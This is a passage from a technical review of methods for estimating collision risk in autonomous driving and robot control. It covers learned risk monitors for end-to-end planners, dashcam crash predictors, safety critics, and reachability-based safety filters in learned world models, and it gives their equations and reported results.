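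They plot the gain without stating its size, and they say all the models perform "quite poorly" on this task, although well above the 5% that guessing would achieve. Neither experiment included a real crash, so the experiments don't show whether simulated crashes help predict real ones.

### Learning from plans that would have collided

An end-to-end planner proposes a path at every moment of a recorded drive. Some of these paths lead to places where other road users then went, so they can serve as positive examples for a risk classifier. RiskMonitor, the estimator by Xiong and colleagues, learns to recognise such plans.

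RiskMonitor adapts loss prediction, in which a small extra network learns to predict how large a main network's error will be. A planner's training error is the sum of hundreds of terms, but RiskMonitor predicts only whether the collision term is positive.

RiskMonitor freezes the planner's weights and takes its tokens as input. These tokens are the lists of numbers from which the planner computes its final outputs. One planning token encodes the ego vehicle's path. For every other road user, motion tokens encode the possible paths, and RiskMonitor first merges these into a single token $h_a$. In UniAD, each token has 256 numbers.

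Cross-attention then relates the plan to the traffic. For a planning token $q$, it computes

$$\alpha_a=\operatorname{softmax}_a\!\left(\frac{(W_Q q)\cdot(W_K h_a)}{\sqrt{d}}\right),\qquad z=\sum_a \alpha_a W_V h_a,$$

where training sets the matrices $W$ and $d$ is the length of the vectors being compared. The weights $\alpha_a$ add up to 1, so $z$ is a summary of the traffic in which the road users that best match the plan count most. RiskMonitor does this several times in parallel with different matrices, and a small network turns the result into a probability. This version, RiskMonitor-T, uses tokens only.

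The stronger version, RiskMonitor-G, adds 119 numbers for each road user:

| Information | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Offset from the ego vehicle along the most likely path, at six moments over three seconds, in two coordinate frames | 24 |
| The same offset for all six possible paths, in one frame | 72 |
| Probabilities of the six paths | 6 |
| Current position, size, heading, type and detection score | 17 |

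A separate branch gives each road user its own score $r_a$, and the output becomes

$$P(\text{collision})=\sigma\!\left(f(z)+\max_a r_a\right),$$

where $f$ is the small network from the first version and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The formula uses the maximum because hitting one road user is enough.

Positive plans are scarce, at about one in thirteen, and Xiong and colleagues compensate in two ways. They use bagging: four copies of RiskMonitor each train on all the positive plans and a different quarter of the negative ones, and the final estimate is the average of the four outputs. They also train with the focal loss,

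$$-\alpha_t(1-p_t)^2\log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer, and $\alpha_t$ is 0.75 for positive plans and 0.25 for negative ones. For a plan that the network already gets right with 90% confidence, the squared factor is 0.01. At 50% confidence it is 0.25, so the harder cases dominate training. Bagging and the weights $\alpha_t$ make danger count for more in training than it does in the recordings, so the raw outputs probably run too high unless someone corrects them for the base rate.

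The label applies the 1.0 m margin described earlier to the recorded paths of other road users. Among the plans of four end-to-end planners, this rule labels 8.09% of UniAD's as positive, 7.69% of VAD's, 7.59% of GenAD's and 7.39% of SparseDrive's.

No car carried out the plans and the label covers near misses, so these percentages are not crash rates. The boxes also line up with fixed axes instead of turning with the vehicle, so a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide at 45° to the axes gets a square box about 4.5 m across. Xiong and colleagues calculate that the four planners enter a new "collision" episode every 26 to 45 seconds.

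The training data also contain only one plan for each recorded moment, the planner's own, so RiskMonitor's test results don't show whether it would correctly rank two proposals for the same scene. RiskMonitor-G seems more likely to rank them correctly, because its offsets change directly with the proposed path.

### Results on nuScenes

Xiong and colleagues trained RiskMonitor on 700 nuScenes scenes and tested it on another 150. Neighbouring frames are very similar, so they calculated the 95% intervals by resampling whole scenes. The rule in the last column applies the 1.0 m test to the planner's own predictions of where others will go.

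| Planner and measure | RiskMonitor-G | RiskMonitor-T | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, AUROC | 90.3% (85.9–94.0) | 82.4% (77.7–86.4) | 78.6% (72.6–84.2) |
| VAD, AUROC | 90.7% (88.3–92.7) | 85.1% (81.9–88.1) | 71.6% (66.7–76.3) |
| GenAD, AUROC | 90.3% (87.3–92.8) | 87.3% (83.7–90.4) | 76.9% (71.9–81.4) |
| SparseDrive, AUROC | 90.8% (88.0–93.1) | 87.6% (84.7–90.3) | 77.8% (72.4–82.8) |
| UniAD, average precision | 61.8% (48.8–72.9) | 36.0% (25.1–46.6) | 36.6% (23.6–55.6) |
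| VAD, average precision | 51.0% (40.9–59.8) | 40.2% (30.3–49.3) | 37.9% (28.3–47.0) |
| GenAD, average precision | 56.0% (48.3–63.8) | 46.1% (36.9–55.1) | 44.2% (34.6–52.7) |
| SparseDrive, average precision | 54.6% (45.7–63.3) | 46.0% (36.2–55.3) | 47.5% (37.2–57.9) |

The rule is more competitive than its AUROC indicates. When the predicted boxes overlap, a collision usually follows in the recording. At the threshold that catches 30% of collisions, 57% to 77% of the rule's alarms are correct. But the rule gives a score of zero to every plan without a predicted overlap, and these plans include 39% to 55% of the collisions. Because the rule can't rank these plans, its precision at 70% recall falls to between 11% and 19%.

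RiskMonitor-T matches the rule's average precision but doesn't significantly beat it on any planner. RiskMonitor-G significantly beats the rule on three of the four planners. On the fourth, SparseDrive, the interval for the difference includes zero (−0.9 to 14.9 points). Xiong and colleagues also ran an ablation on UniAD, adding components one at a time. Most of the gain came from the geometry, which raised average precision by 17.2 points (7.0 to 28.0), and scoring each road user separately added another 8.7 (2.9 to 14.1). The gain from geometry suggests that the tokens alone don't give a small network easy access to the distances that determine the label.

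General measures of uncertainty did much worse. Monte Carlo dropout runs part of the planner several times while randomly switching off some of its units, and uses the spread of the resulting plans as a sign of risk. Xiong and colleagues tried it only on UniAD, where its AUROC was 64.0% (58.9–68.7) and its average precision was 11.6% (7.9–16.1), not far above the 8.09% expected from guessing. The spread measures the planner's uncertainty about where to go, which can be low even when the planned path leads into another car.

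Xiong and colleagues also tested a formula that integrates predicted positions over the ego vehicle's footprint and treats road users and time steps as independent. Its AUROC was between 70.9% and 76.2%. On UniAD, performance fell slightly each time they widened the assumed uncertainty, which is consistent with probability dilution. Even at the narrowest setting, though, the formula performed much worse than RiskMonitor-G.

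Results for whole events are less encouraging than the AUROC. Xiong and colleagues treat a run of consecutive positive frames as one collision episode, and count it as detected if an alarm occurs during it or in the three seconds before it. The table gives the share of episodes that RiskMonitor-G detects, with 95% intervals, at three false-alarm rates.

| Planner | One false alarm every 2 minutes | Every minute | Every 30 seconds |
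|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 52.7% (40.6–65.1) | 68.8% (58.3–79.5) | 83.9% (75.0–92.0) |
| VAD | 33.6% (24.3–43.4) | 45.5% (35.7–55.2) | 70.9% (63.7–78.6) |
| GenAD | 47.8% (37.9–58.0) | 68.7% (58.7–78.0) | 77.4% (68.2–85.1) |
| SparseDrive | 54.0% (42.5–64.5) | 58.4% (47.7–68.8) | 73.4% (64.1–82.5) |

A car that braked at each alarm would brake needlessly every two minutes and still miss about half of the episodes. The rule also compares better with RiskMonitor-G here. At one false alarm per minute on SparseDrive, it detects 66.4% of episodes, more than RiskMonitor-G does, although the difference is within the margin of error.

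A monitor built on a planner's outputs depends on what the planner perceives. Between 10.6% and 20.7% of the collisions involve an object that the planner did not detect. RiskMonitor-G still catches many of these collisions on three of the planners (75.0% on VAD, 63.8% on GenAD and 77.6% on SparseDrive) when its threshold is set so that 10% of safe plans raise an alarm.

On UniAD, it catches only 17.5% (7 of 40) of collisions with undetected objects, compared with 78.8% of those with detected objects. UniAD's later stages receive only the road users it is tracking, so RiskMonitor-G gets no geometry for the others. For the other three planners, RiskMonitor reads a larger set of candidate objects, probably including some whose confidence was too low to count as detections. RiskMonitor cannot produce a score when UniAD tracks no vehicles, so the UniAD results exclude 1,369 of the 6,019 test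 frames.

The tokens also differ from one recorded drive to the next. When Xiong and colleagues plotted UniAD's planning tokens, many test tokens fell in areas with few or no training tokens, and one of these areas contained mostly false alarms. All the drives come from one dataset, so tokens from a new city or a new set of cameras could well differ even more from the training tokens.

### Measuring what a plan depends on

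*Can Attribution Predict Risk?* looks for warning signs in a different place, the parts of the camera images on which a plan depends. Its method divides the six camera images into small patches and searches for a set $S$ of patches that scores highly on

$$F(S)=-\lambda_1\lVert \hat y(S)-\hat y\rVert+\lambda_2\lVert \hat y(V\setminus S)-\hat y\rVert.$$

Here $\hat y$ is the original plan, $\hat y(S)$ the plan when the planner receives only the patches in $S$, and $\hat y(V\setminus S)$ the plan when it receives all the other patches. A set scores highly if the plan hardly changes with those patches alone and changes a lot without them. The search first ranks groups of neighbouring patches, then the patches within each group. The result is an attribution map, which gives each pixel a score for its influence on the plan.

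Three numbers summarise the map. Entropy measures how widely the responsibility spreads over all pixels, spatial variance measures how widely it spreads within each image, and the Gini coefficient measures how unequally it is divided among the six cameras. The idea is that a plan is fragile if it depends on one small area or one camera. A logistic regression uses these three numbers to predict whether the plan will overlap with another object in the recording.

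The AUROC was 76.8% for the planner BridgeAD, 77.0% for UniAD and 76.5% for GenAD, with margins of three to four points. When the regression was fitted to 80% of the scenes and tested on the rest, the AUROC averaged 76.3%, 78.2% and 77.9% respectively over 20 random splits, with margins of six to nine points. The signal therefore generalizes to new scenes from the same dataset. These values are not comparable with RiskMonitor's 90%, because the collision labels differ.

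*Can Attribution Predict Risk?* tests whether the attribution maps reflect more than how crowded a scene is. Ten simple features, such as the ego vehicle's speed and the number of objects within 5 m, gave an AUROC of 70.2% on BridgeAD, 68.9% on UniAD and 47.7% on GenAD. Adding the three attribution numbers raised it to 80.2%, 79.4% and 77.2%, so the maps contain information that the simple features lack. On BridgeAD and UniAD, however, the simple features already provide much of the signal with almost no computation.

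The fragile-plan explanation is less certain than the correlation. Entropy is the best single predictor on BridgeAD and UniAD, but on GenAD its AUROC is only 60.6% and spatial variance is the best predictor. Using a simpler attribution method, which masks parts of the images at random, lowered the combined AUROC to between 64% and 73%.

The search is also too slow to stop a dangerous plan, because it takes 174 to 1,270 seconds per sample, depending on the planner, and a plan covers only a few seconds. It could help developers audit a planner before release, but *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* warns against treating the AUROC as a safety certificate.

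### Dashcam footage of real crashes

Dashcams provide what nuScenes lacks, footage of real collisions. Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *BADAS*, use videos from the dashcam company Nexar to train a network that estimates

$$p_t=P(\text{ego collision within the horizon}\mid f_1,\dots,f_t),$$

where $f_1,\dots,f_t$ are the video frames so far. The formula contains no proposed action. Near misses that required an emergency manoeuvre also count as positive, so despite the notation, the network predicts emergencies in general.

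Many earlier datasets were unsuitable for this purpose because they included any accident visible to the camera. Goldshmidt and colleagues reviewed three of them and found that 40% to 92% of the accidents did not involve the car that was filming. A network trained on such videos learns to raise an alarm even for crashes that don't involve its own car.

The Nexar test set has 1,344 clips, half of them positive. The version of BADAS trained on 1,500 public videos reached an average precision of 86%, and a commercial version trained on 40,000 videos reached 91%. Two older learned predictors and a rule-based warning system scored between 48% and 58%. Random guessing would score 50%.

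Average precision depends strongly on the base rate. On DoTA, another of the test sets, the commercial version reached an average precision of 95% but an AUROC of only 72%. Random guessing would give an average precision of 89% on that set, because 327 of its 367 clips are positive.

In *Beyond the Beep*, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2026) expanded the training set to 178,500 labelled videos. On the Nexar test, average precision rose from 92.5% to 94.0%, averaged over predictions made 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds before the event. The false-alarm rate changed more, falling from 10.9% to 4.6% (from about 73 to 31 of the 672 normal clips). At that rate, a car that judged every two seconds of ordinary driving separately would still raise a false alarm about every 43 seconds.

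Goldshmidt and colleagues found the new videos by running the earlier version of BADAS over millions of unlabelled drives and sending the clips with high risk scores to human reviewers. This is an efficient way to find and correct false alarms, but it may hide some weaknesses, because dangers that the earlier version failed to recognise would not have reached the reviewers. To fill some of the gaps, they also searched by weather, road type and objects such as animals. Animals remain the hardest of the ten groups in their test of rare situations, although the share of these events that the network detects in advance rose from 66.1% to 78.9%.

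Another limit is how early anyone can recognise the danger. For the 2025 study, ten people trained in defensive driving watched 726 events and marked when they would have reacted. The median mark was 1.7 seconds before impact. A vehicle travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary car is then 25.5 m away. If it takes another half second to start braking at 6 m/s², it needs 26.25 m to stop, so it hits the car at 3 m/s.

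Unlike RiskMonitor, a dashcam predictor estimates risk from the state alone, so it can't help a planner choose between actions. Its score also reflects what the drivers in the training videos tended to do next, so it may be wrong for a vehicle that brakes earlier or follows more closely than they did.

The latest version, *BADAS-3.0* (Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini, 2026), keeps the video-only risk score and adds a separate "safety selector" that compares actions. The network proposes six 6.4-second trajectories, and the selector ranks them using their shapes and the risk score. Without the selector, the network would favour the trajectory closest to what the human driver did, even if that driver crashed.

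The selector was trained on 30,696 short video clips with annotated paths for every road user, which were used to check which of the six trajectories would have collided. The correct choice is the collision-free trajectory closest to the driver's own. Unlike RiskMonitor, the selector therefore learns from several proposals for the same scene. But its labels rest on the same assumption as RiskMonitor's, that everyone else would have moved exactly as they did in the recording.

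### What recordings cannot show

This assumption can make a safe plan look dangerous. Suppose a plan moves the ego vehicle into the next lane, 12 m ahead of a car that kept a steady speed in the recording. If the replayed car reaches the ego vehicle's position, the plan counts as a collision, even though a real driver would probably have slowed down.

The opposite error, labelling a dangerous plan as safe, can also occur. A pedestrian may have waited at the kerb because the recorded car kept going. If the plan slows down, a real pedestrian might step into the road, but the recorded one stays at the kerb, so the plan is labelled safe. An estimator trained on such labels learns both errors, and a test that uses the same labels cannot reveal them.

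In recordings, every plan also starts from a situation that a human driver reached. A planner that controls the car can drift too close to the lane edge or arrive at a junction too fast, and must then plan from there. Open-loop tests include none of these situations, so they test an estimator in the states where it may be needed least. Xiong and colleagues used simulated emergencies in which the plan does move the car, and found that braking on RiskMonitor-G's alarms reduced UniAD's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%.

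The nuScenes test drives, which total 50 minutes, are also too short to measure rare false alarms. A monitor with one false alarm per hour would produce 0.8 on average in that time, and a monitor that produced none could have a true rate as high as 3.6 per hour at 95% confidence. Measuring a rate of one per hour to within about 20% would take roughly 100 hours of driving. The recordings would also need to be continuous, because the nuScenes drives consist of separate 20-second scenes, which cut off any alarm or hazard that lasts beyond the end of a scene.

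## Safety critics and look-ahead in learned models

A safety critic estimates $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the probability of a later failure if the vehicle takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the policy $\pi$ drives from then on. It can learn from single steps because it uses its own estimate for the next state in place of the unknown outcome. A classifier trained on recordings needs the outcome of an episode before it can use any part of that episode, and its labels assume that other road users do not react to the ego vehicle. A critic avoids both limits if it learns from a vehicle that interacts with them, usually in a simulator.

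### The critic's update

Let $C(s')$ be 1 if the vehicle has failed in the next state $s'$, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. After an action, the vehicle either fails at once or survives the step and may fail later, so the probability of ever failing is

$$Q(s,a)=E\big[C(s')+(1-C(s'))\,Q(s',a')\big].$$

The expectation averages over the possible next states and over the policy's next action $a'$. This equation has a gap. A car that stands still for ever passes from each state to an identical one, and the equation reduces to $Q=Q$, which any number satisfies. The usual repair is a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

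$$Q(s,a)=E\big[C(s')+(1-C(s'))\,\gamma\,Q(s',a')\big].$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the standing car gives $Q=0.9\,Q$, and only zero satisfies that.

During training, each step of driving gives one sample of the right-hand side, computed with the current network and used as the target for $Q(s,a)$. Training then updates the network to reduce the squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and this target. The average of the targets minimises the mean squared difference, so the output approaches an expected value instead of a yes or no.

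In a simple example, a vehicle approaches a stationary car on a wet road. Its state is far, near or crashed. A safe stop ends the episode without failure. In the near state, the policy brakes three times out of four and otherwise holds its speed. All values start at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and each update recalculates every value from the previous ones.

| State and action | Result | First update | Second update | True probability |
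|---|---|---|---|---|
| far, brake | stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| far, hold speed | near | 0 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| near, brake | stops (80%) or crashes (20%) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| near, hold speed | crashes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first update captures only immediate crashes. The second carries their risk back one step. The average risk in the near state is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.40, and the discount reduces it to 0.36. In a longer chain, each update would carry the risk estimate back one more step, along with any errors in it, and these errors can accumulate.

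The value of 0.36 applies only to this policy. Holding speed in the far state would have a value of 0.18 if the policy always braked in the near state, and 0.90 if it never did. A critic trained on a reckless driver's data will therefore reject actions that a careful driver could take safely.

### What discounting does

Discounting makes distant crashes look unlikely. With a discount factor of 0.9, a crash that is certain to happen 20 steps after the action's immediate result has a value of $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12. An action with a 12% chance of an immediate crash and no risk afterwards has about the same value. The output is still a probability, but it is the probability that the vehicle crashes before a random timer ends the drive, where the timer has a 10% chance of running out after each step.

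The threshold for vetoing an action can determine whether the vehicle still has room to stop. Suppose a vehicle travels at 15 m/s towards a stationary car, makes ten decisions a second and follows a policy that never brakes. With a threshold of 0.2, the veto triggers 16 steps before impact, at a distance of 24 m, and braking at 6 m/s² stops the vehicle in 18.75 m. With a threshold of 0.35, it triggers at 15 m, and the vehicle hits the car at about 6.7 m/s despite the same braking. The crash was certain from the start under this policy, so the thresholds do not correspond to crash risks of 20% and 35%.

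A higher discount factor weakens the effect ($0.99^{20}$ is 0.82), but values then take more updates to converge and errors accumulate over more steps.

### Filtering actions with a critic

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) uses a critic to restrict which actions a robot may try while it learns. In SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), the robot first practises an easier task in a setting where failures are tolerable, and the critic learns from those failures. The robot then moves to a harder task, where it discards every proposed action whose critic value exceeds a limit $\varepsilon$. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest value. The SQRL formula checks the current state for failure instead of the next one, which multiplies every value defined above by $\gamma$ and changes nothing else.

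Early in training, the policy acts almost at random. A critic trained on data from that period would rate even cautious actions as dangerous, because reckless ones follow them. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on data from the filtered policy, so that it estimates an action's risk assuming that later actions will also be filtered.

In their safety lemma, Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a policy filtered in this way has a discounted failure probability of at most $\varepsilon$. The policy picks only actions that the critic values at $\varepsilon$ or less, so the average of those values can't exceed $\varepsilon$. The proof assumes that the critic gives the true failure probability for every state-action pair in its experience, and that the practice data cover every state and action that comes up in the new task. Srinivasan and colleagues state that they make these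 assumptions for the analysis and not in their experiments.

Two further assumptions fit driving badly. The first is that from every non-failure state, some action leads to another non-failure state. A car travelling at 15 m/s towards a wall one metre away has not failed yet, but no action can prevent a crash. The second is that any step that can lead to a failure state does so with a probability above $\varepsilon$, which excludes collisions that are unlikely at any given moment. Without this second assumption, a vehicle can satisfy the limit and still be likely to crash within seconds. If it has a 1.1% chance of crashing at every step, its discounted failure probability at $\gamma=0.9$ is 10%, which satisfies $\varepsilon=0.1$. At ten steps a second, its chance of crashing within ten seconds is 67%.

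The experiments used simulated robots, not road vehicles. A four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 m/s fell in about 5% of attempts while learning to walk at 0.4 m/s, and an unfiltered learner fell about three times as often. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell into the lava in only 1% of attempts. Raising the limit from $\varepsilon=0.05$ to $\varepsilon=0.2$ made the agent cross the bridge instead of taking the long way round. When a robot hand had to rotate a cube, SQRL dropped it least often of all the methods, but the unfiltered learner did the task better.

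### Overestimating danger on purpose

A filter that searches for low values will tend to find actions whose risk the critic underestimates. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, counter this by training the critic to err upwards. They minimise

$$\alpha\Big(E_{a\sim D}[Q(s,a)]-E_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12E\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big],$$

where $y$ is the usual training target, $D$ the stored data, and $\alpha$ the weight of the added caution. The term in brackets pushes values down for actions in the data and up for actions that the current policy would choose. If the policy chooses the same actions as the data contain, the two halves cancel. The extra caution therefore falls mainly on actions that the policy favours and the critic has little evidence about.

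The robot then samples up to 100 actions and executes the one with the lowest value. The limit that an action must meet changes each training round. It is $(1-\gamma)$ times the difference between the permitted failure rate and the previous round's failure rate, so it becomes stricter after a round with more failures.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy's failure probability after each update is at most

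$$\chi+\zeta-n\Delta+n^2\gamma k\sqrt{2\delta},\qquad n=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\chi$ is the permitted failure probability, $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and $\Delta$ is the deliberate overestimation. The last term accounts for the change in the policy, where $\delta$ limits the size of that change and $k$ is the largest average shift in risk it causes in any state. With $\delta=0.01$ and $k=0.01$, this term is 0.13 at $\gamma=0.9$ but 14 at $\gamma=0.99$. A failure probability can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing in the second case unless the policy changes far more slowly or $\Delta$ is large.

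In five simulated robot tasks, the method cut catastrophic failures during learning by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. It could not eliminate them, because the critic can learn to recognize failure only from examples of it.

Later methods handle rejected actions differently. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety Modulator Actor-Critic Method in Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a second network that shifts the proposed action as little as possible while lowering its expected safety penalty. The main policy can then pursue its task without weighing safety against reward. They tested the method on a hovering drone.

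### Collision probability at every horizon

A discounted value blends how likely a crash is with how soon it would come. CollisionPro, the method of *Collision Probability Distribution Estimation via Temporal Difference Learning*, keeps the two apart. Its network has 20 outputs, which give the probability of a collision within 0.1 s, 0.2 s and so on up to 2.0 s. Each output learns from the next shorter one in the following state:

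$$p_i(s)=E\big[C(s')+(1-C(s'))\,p_{i-1}(s')\big],\qquad p_0=0.$$

The horizon shrinks by one step each time, so the equation needs no discount. If the vehicle in the braking example holds its speed in the far state, $p_1$ is 0 and $p_2$ is 0.40, which is the true probability. The actual training targets blend predictions over up to ten steps, and the loss penalises outputs that are outside the range 0 to 1 or that decrease as the horizon lengthens.

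The developers trained CollisionPro in the driving simulator CARLA on 2,000 episodes, of which 744 ended in a collision. Collisions were common because the ego vehicle drove 25% above the speed limit and other cars often ignored traffic lights or followed too closely. The network receives three successive bird's-eye images. Training draws collision samples ten times as often as other samples and, as in importance sampling, gives them one tenth of the weight.

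The table shows how many of 50 new collisions the two-second output detected, by the time left before impact and the alarm threshold.

| Time before impact | Threshold 1.25% | Threshold 5% | Threshold 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.4 s | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.4–0.8 s | 100% | 98% | 92% |
| 0.8–1.2 s | 98% | 88% | 72% |
| 1.2–1.6 s | 96% | 64% | 50% |
| 1.6–2.0 s | 88% | 66% | 38% |

In half of the collisions, CollisionPro with a threshold of 20% gives about 1.25 s of warning, which is the time a car at 15 m/s needs to stop. A threshold of 1.25% catches nearly all of them, but the developers give no false-alarm rate. They argue that a safe outcome does not contradict a forecast of a small collision probability. That is true of a single forecast, but a car that brakes whenever the forecast reaches 1.25% will brake often, and if the forecasts are accurate, 79 out of 80 alarms at exactly that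 level are needless.

CollisionPro estimates risk from the state alone, for one fixed policy. Its developers leave a version that also uses the action for future work, and they expect it to suit only a limited set of distinct actions, such as changing lane or staying in lane.

### Whether the vehicle could still avoid the failure

A critic forecasts what happens under a particular policy. For a veto it is often more useful to know whether the vehicle could still escape after the proposed action. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, computes this. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, write it as

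$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\Big\}.$$

The margin $\ell(s)$ is negative in a failure state. It could be, for example, the gap to an obstacle in metres. The function $f(s,a)$ gives the state reached by taking action $a$ in state $s$. The maximum selects the best action at every step, and the minimum keeps the smallest margin along the way. If $V$ is negative, the vehicle will fail whatever it does.

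The two methods disagree about the first state below, in which a vehicle approaches a stationary car. They agree about the second state only if the critic does not discount. In both states, the vehicle makes ten decisions a second and can brake at up to 6 m/s².

| Speed and gap | Policy | Critic, no discount | Critic, $\gamma=0.9$ | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s, 25 m | never brakes | 1 | 0.19 | avoidable, with 6.25 m to spare |
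| 30 m/s, 70 m | always brakes fully | 1 | 0.02 | unavoidable |

In the first state, the critic correctly predicts that this policy will crash, while reachability shows that braking would still prevent it. The critic's prediction is needed to decide whether a planner should replace the policy, and the reachability result is needed for a veto designed to intervene as late as possible. In the other state, a crash is unavoidable because stopping from 30 m/s takes 75 m. The discounted critic still gives this state a value of only 0.02, because the impact is 3.7 s away.

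Reachability counts a state as safe even if only a perfect response would avoid the failure, so a vehicle that drives to the limit of this safe set depends on a fallback that brakes immediately and fully. A critic trained on the fallback's real behaviour would account for its delays and mistakes.

### Looking ahead in a learned world model

Exact reachability requires a state with only a few variables and equations for how everything in the scene moves. Nakamura and colleagues replace the equations with a world model, a network that learns from recorded experience how actions change what the sensors pick up. Their filter encodes the current camera image as a list of numbers $z$, called a latent state. It predicts the latent state $\hat z'$ that the proposed action would produce and evaluates $V(\hat z')$. If the value is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a learned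 safety policy takes over.

A small classifier, trained on images with and without a visible failure, provides the margin $\ell(z)$. The value function and safety policy then learn by trial and error entirely within the world model's predictions, so this stage causes no real accidents. In the vehicle test, each predicted sequence starts from a real observation and lasts 25 steps, to limit how far the predictions drift from familiar data.

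If the world model's predictions are random, the equation uses the average value of the next state:

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a E\big[V(\hat z')\big]\Big\}.$$

A filter that relies on the average predicted margin can allow a dangerous action. If an action leaves 6 m to spare nine times out of ten and ends 2 m inside another car the tenth time, the average margin is 5.2 m, and the filter would allow the action despite its 10% chance of a collision. Nakamura and colleagues mention that the filter could use the worst of several predictions instead of the average, but neither method gives the probability of a collision.

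The only vehicle in their experiments is a simulated Dubins car, a simplified model that moves at constant speed, in this case 1 m/s. It can turn left, turn right or go straight to get past a round obstacle. The world model learned from 2,000 drives with random steering. The problem is small enough to solve exactly, so the researchers could check every answer. The filter classified 97.6% of states correctly from images and the car's heading, compared with 98.0% for a version that received the exact position and equations of motion. In only 0.3% of all states did it give a safe rating when a collision was unavoidable. From 250 starting points where escape was possible, its safety policy avoided the obstacle 240 times, compared with 246 for the version with exact information.

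These are good results on a very easy problem. A Dubins car can't brake, and nothing else in the scene moves. The filter was also limited by the world model's training data. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on drives without right turns, the filter classified states as unrecoverable if only a right turn could prevent failure.

The reachability filter was compared with a safety critic, SQRL, on a simulated robot arm that had to lift a block without knocking over the two blocks beside it. Both methods used the same world model and failure classifier. The SQRL critic learned the values of a policy that minimises risk, so, like the filter, it assumed careful behaviour after the proposed action. The main difference was the update rule.

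| Filter | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL critic, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL critic, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent reachability | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Each row covers 50 runs, so the gap between 20% and 22% is a single run. Stronger evidence is that the critic with the stricter limit prevented about as many accidents as reachability but brought the arm almost to a standstill. In one failed run, the reachability value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. An estimator used for look-ahead needs to signal danger before the failure happens, as the reachability value did here.

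The method also worked on a real robot arm that lifted an open bag of sweets. With a poorly trained policy, the filter reduced the runs with a spill from 11 of 15 to 4 of 15, a drop of 63.6%.

### When the predictions themselves are wrong

A world model can predict a safe outcome for a dangerous action when its training data contain no examples of the danger. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a model of a Dubins car whose training data include no drives into a forbidden area. When the car heads into the area, the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place outside. A filter that relies on this prediction will let the car drive in.

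Their remedy, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar transitions as failures. Several networks predict the next latent state, each as a probability distribution, and the uncertainty is

$$u=H\Big(\tfrac1K\sum_k \hat f_k\Big)-\tfrac1K\sum_k H(\hat f_k),$$

where $\hat f_k$ is the prediction of network $k$ and $H$ is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide spread, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero, because the situation is random but familiar. If each network makes a confident prediction and the predictions differ, $u$ is large. This separation matters for driving, where a familiar junction can be hard to predict simply because drivers choose different exits.

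Seo and colleagues set the limit on $u$ with conformal prediction, a method that derives a threshold from data held back from training. For each held-back run, they find a level that only a small share of its values of $u$ exceed. They then set the limit so that most of these levels fall below it. With 99 runs and an allowance of 10%, the limit is the 90th smallest level. The reachability calculation uses the lower of two margins, one for known failures and one for how far $u$ is below the limit, so the filter also steers away from states that lead to unfamiliar situations.

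The guarantee covers only false alarms on runs like those in the training data. At most 10% of such runs should contain more than the permitted share of alarms. The guarantee does not ensure that an unfamiliar situation will exceed the limit, and the prediction may be wrong even in a familiar one.

In one Dubins car test, the training data contained 1,000 safe drives and no failures. UNISafe correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the uncertainty limit by 0.3 cut the figure for unsafe states to 43%, so the result depends heavily on how that limit is calibrated. The test also favours the method, because the forbidden area was exactly the area the training drives had never entered, whereas many unfamiliar places on real roads are safe.

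In a harder test, a simulated robot arm has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block lands on the bottom one. The test covers 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Reachability with conservative training | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| Latent reachability | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
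| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe prevented a third of the failures that remained with ordinary latent reachability, but it overrode the policy about five times as often. The method in the last row uses a simpler uncertainty measure that does not separate randomness from unfamiliarity. It had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

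The second row uses a training method from the same family as the one Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapted to overestimate danger. Reachability did worse with this method than without it. This doesn't refute Bharadhwaj and colleagues' results, because Seo and colleagues applied the method to a different update and trained on a fixed dataset. But it suggests that making predictions more cautious in general is a poor substitute for detecting which ones are unreliable.

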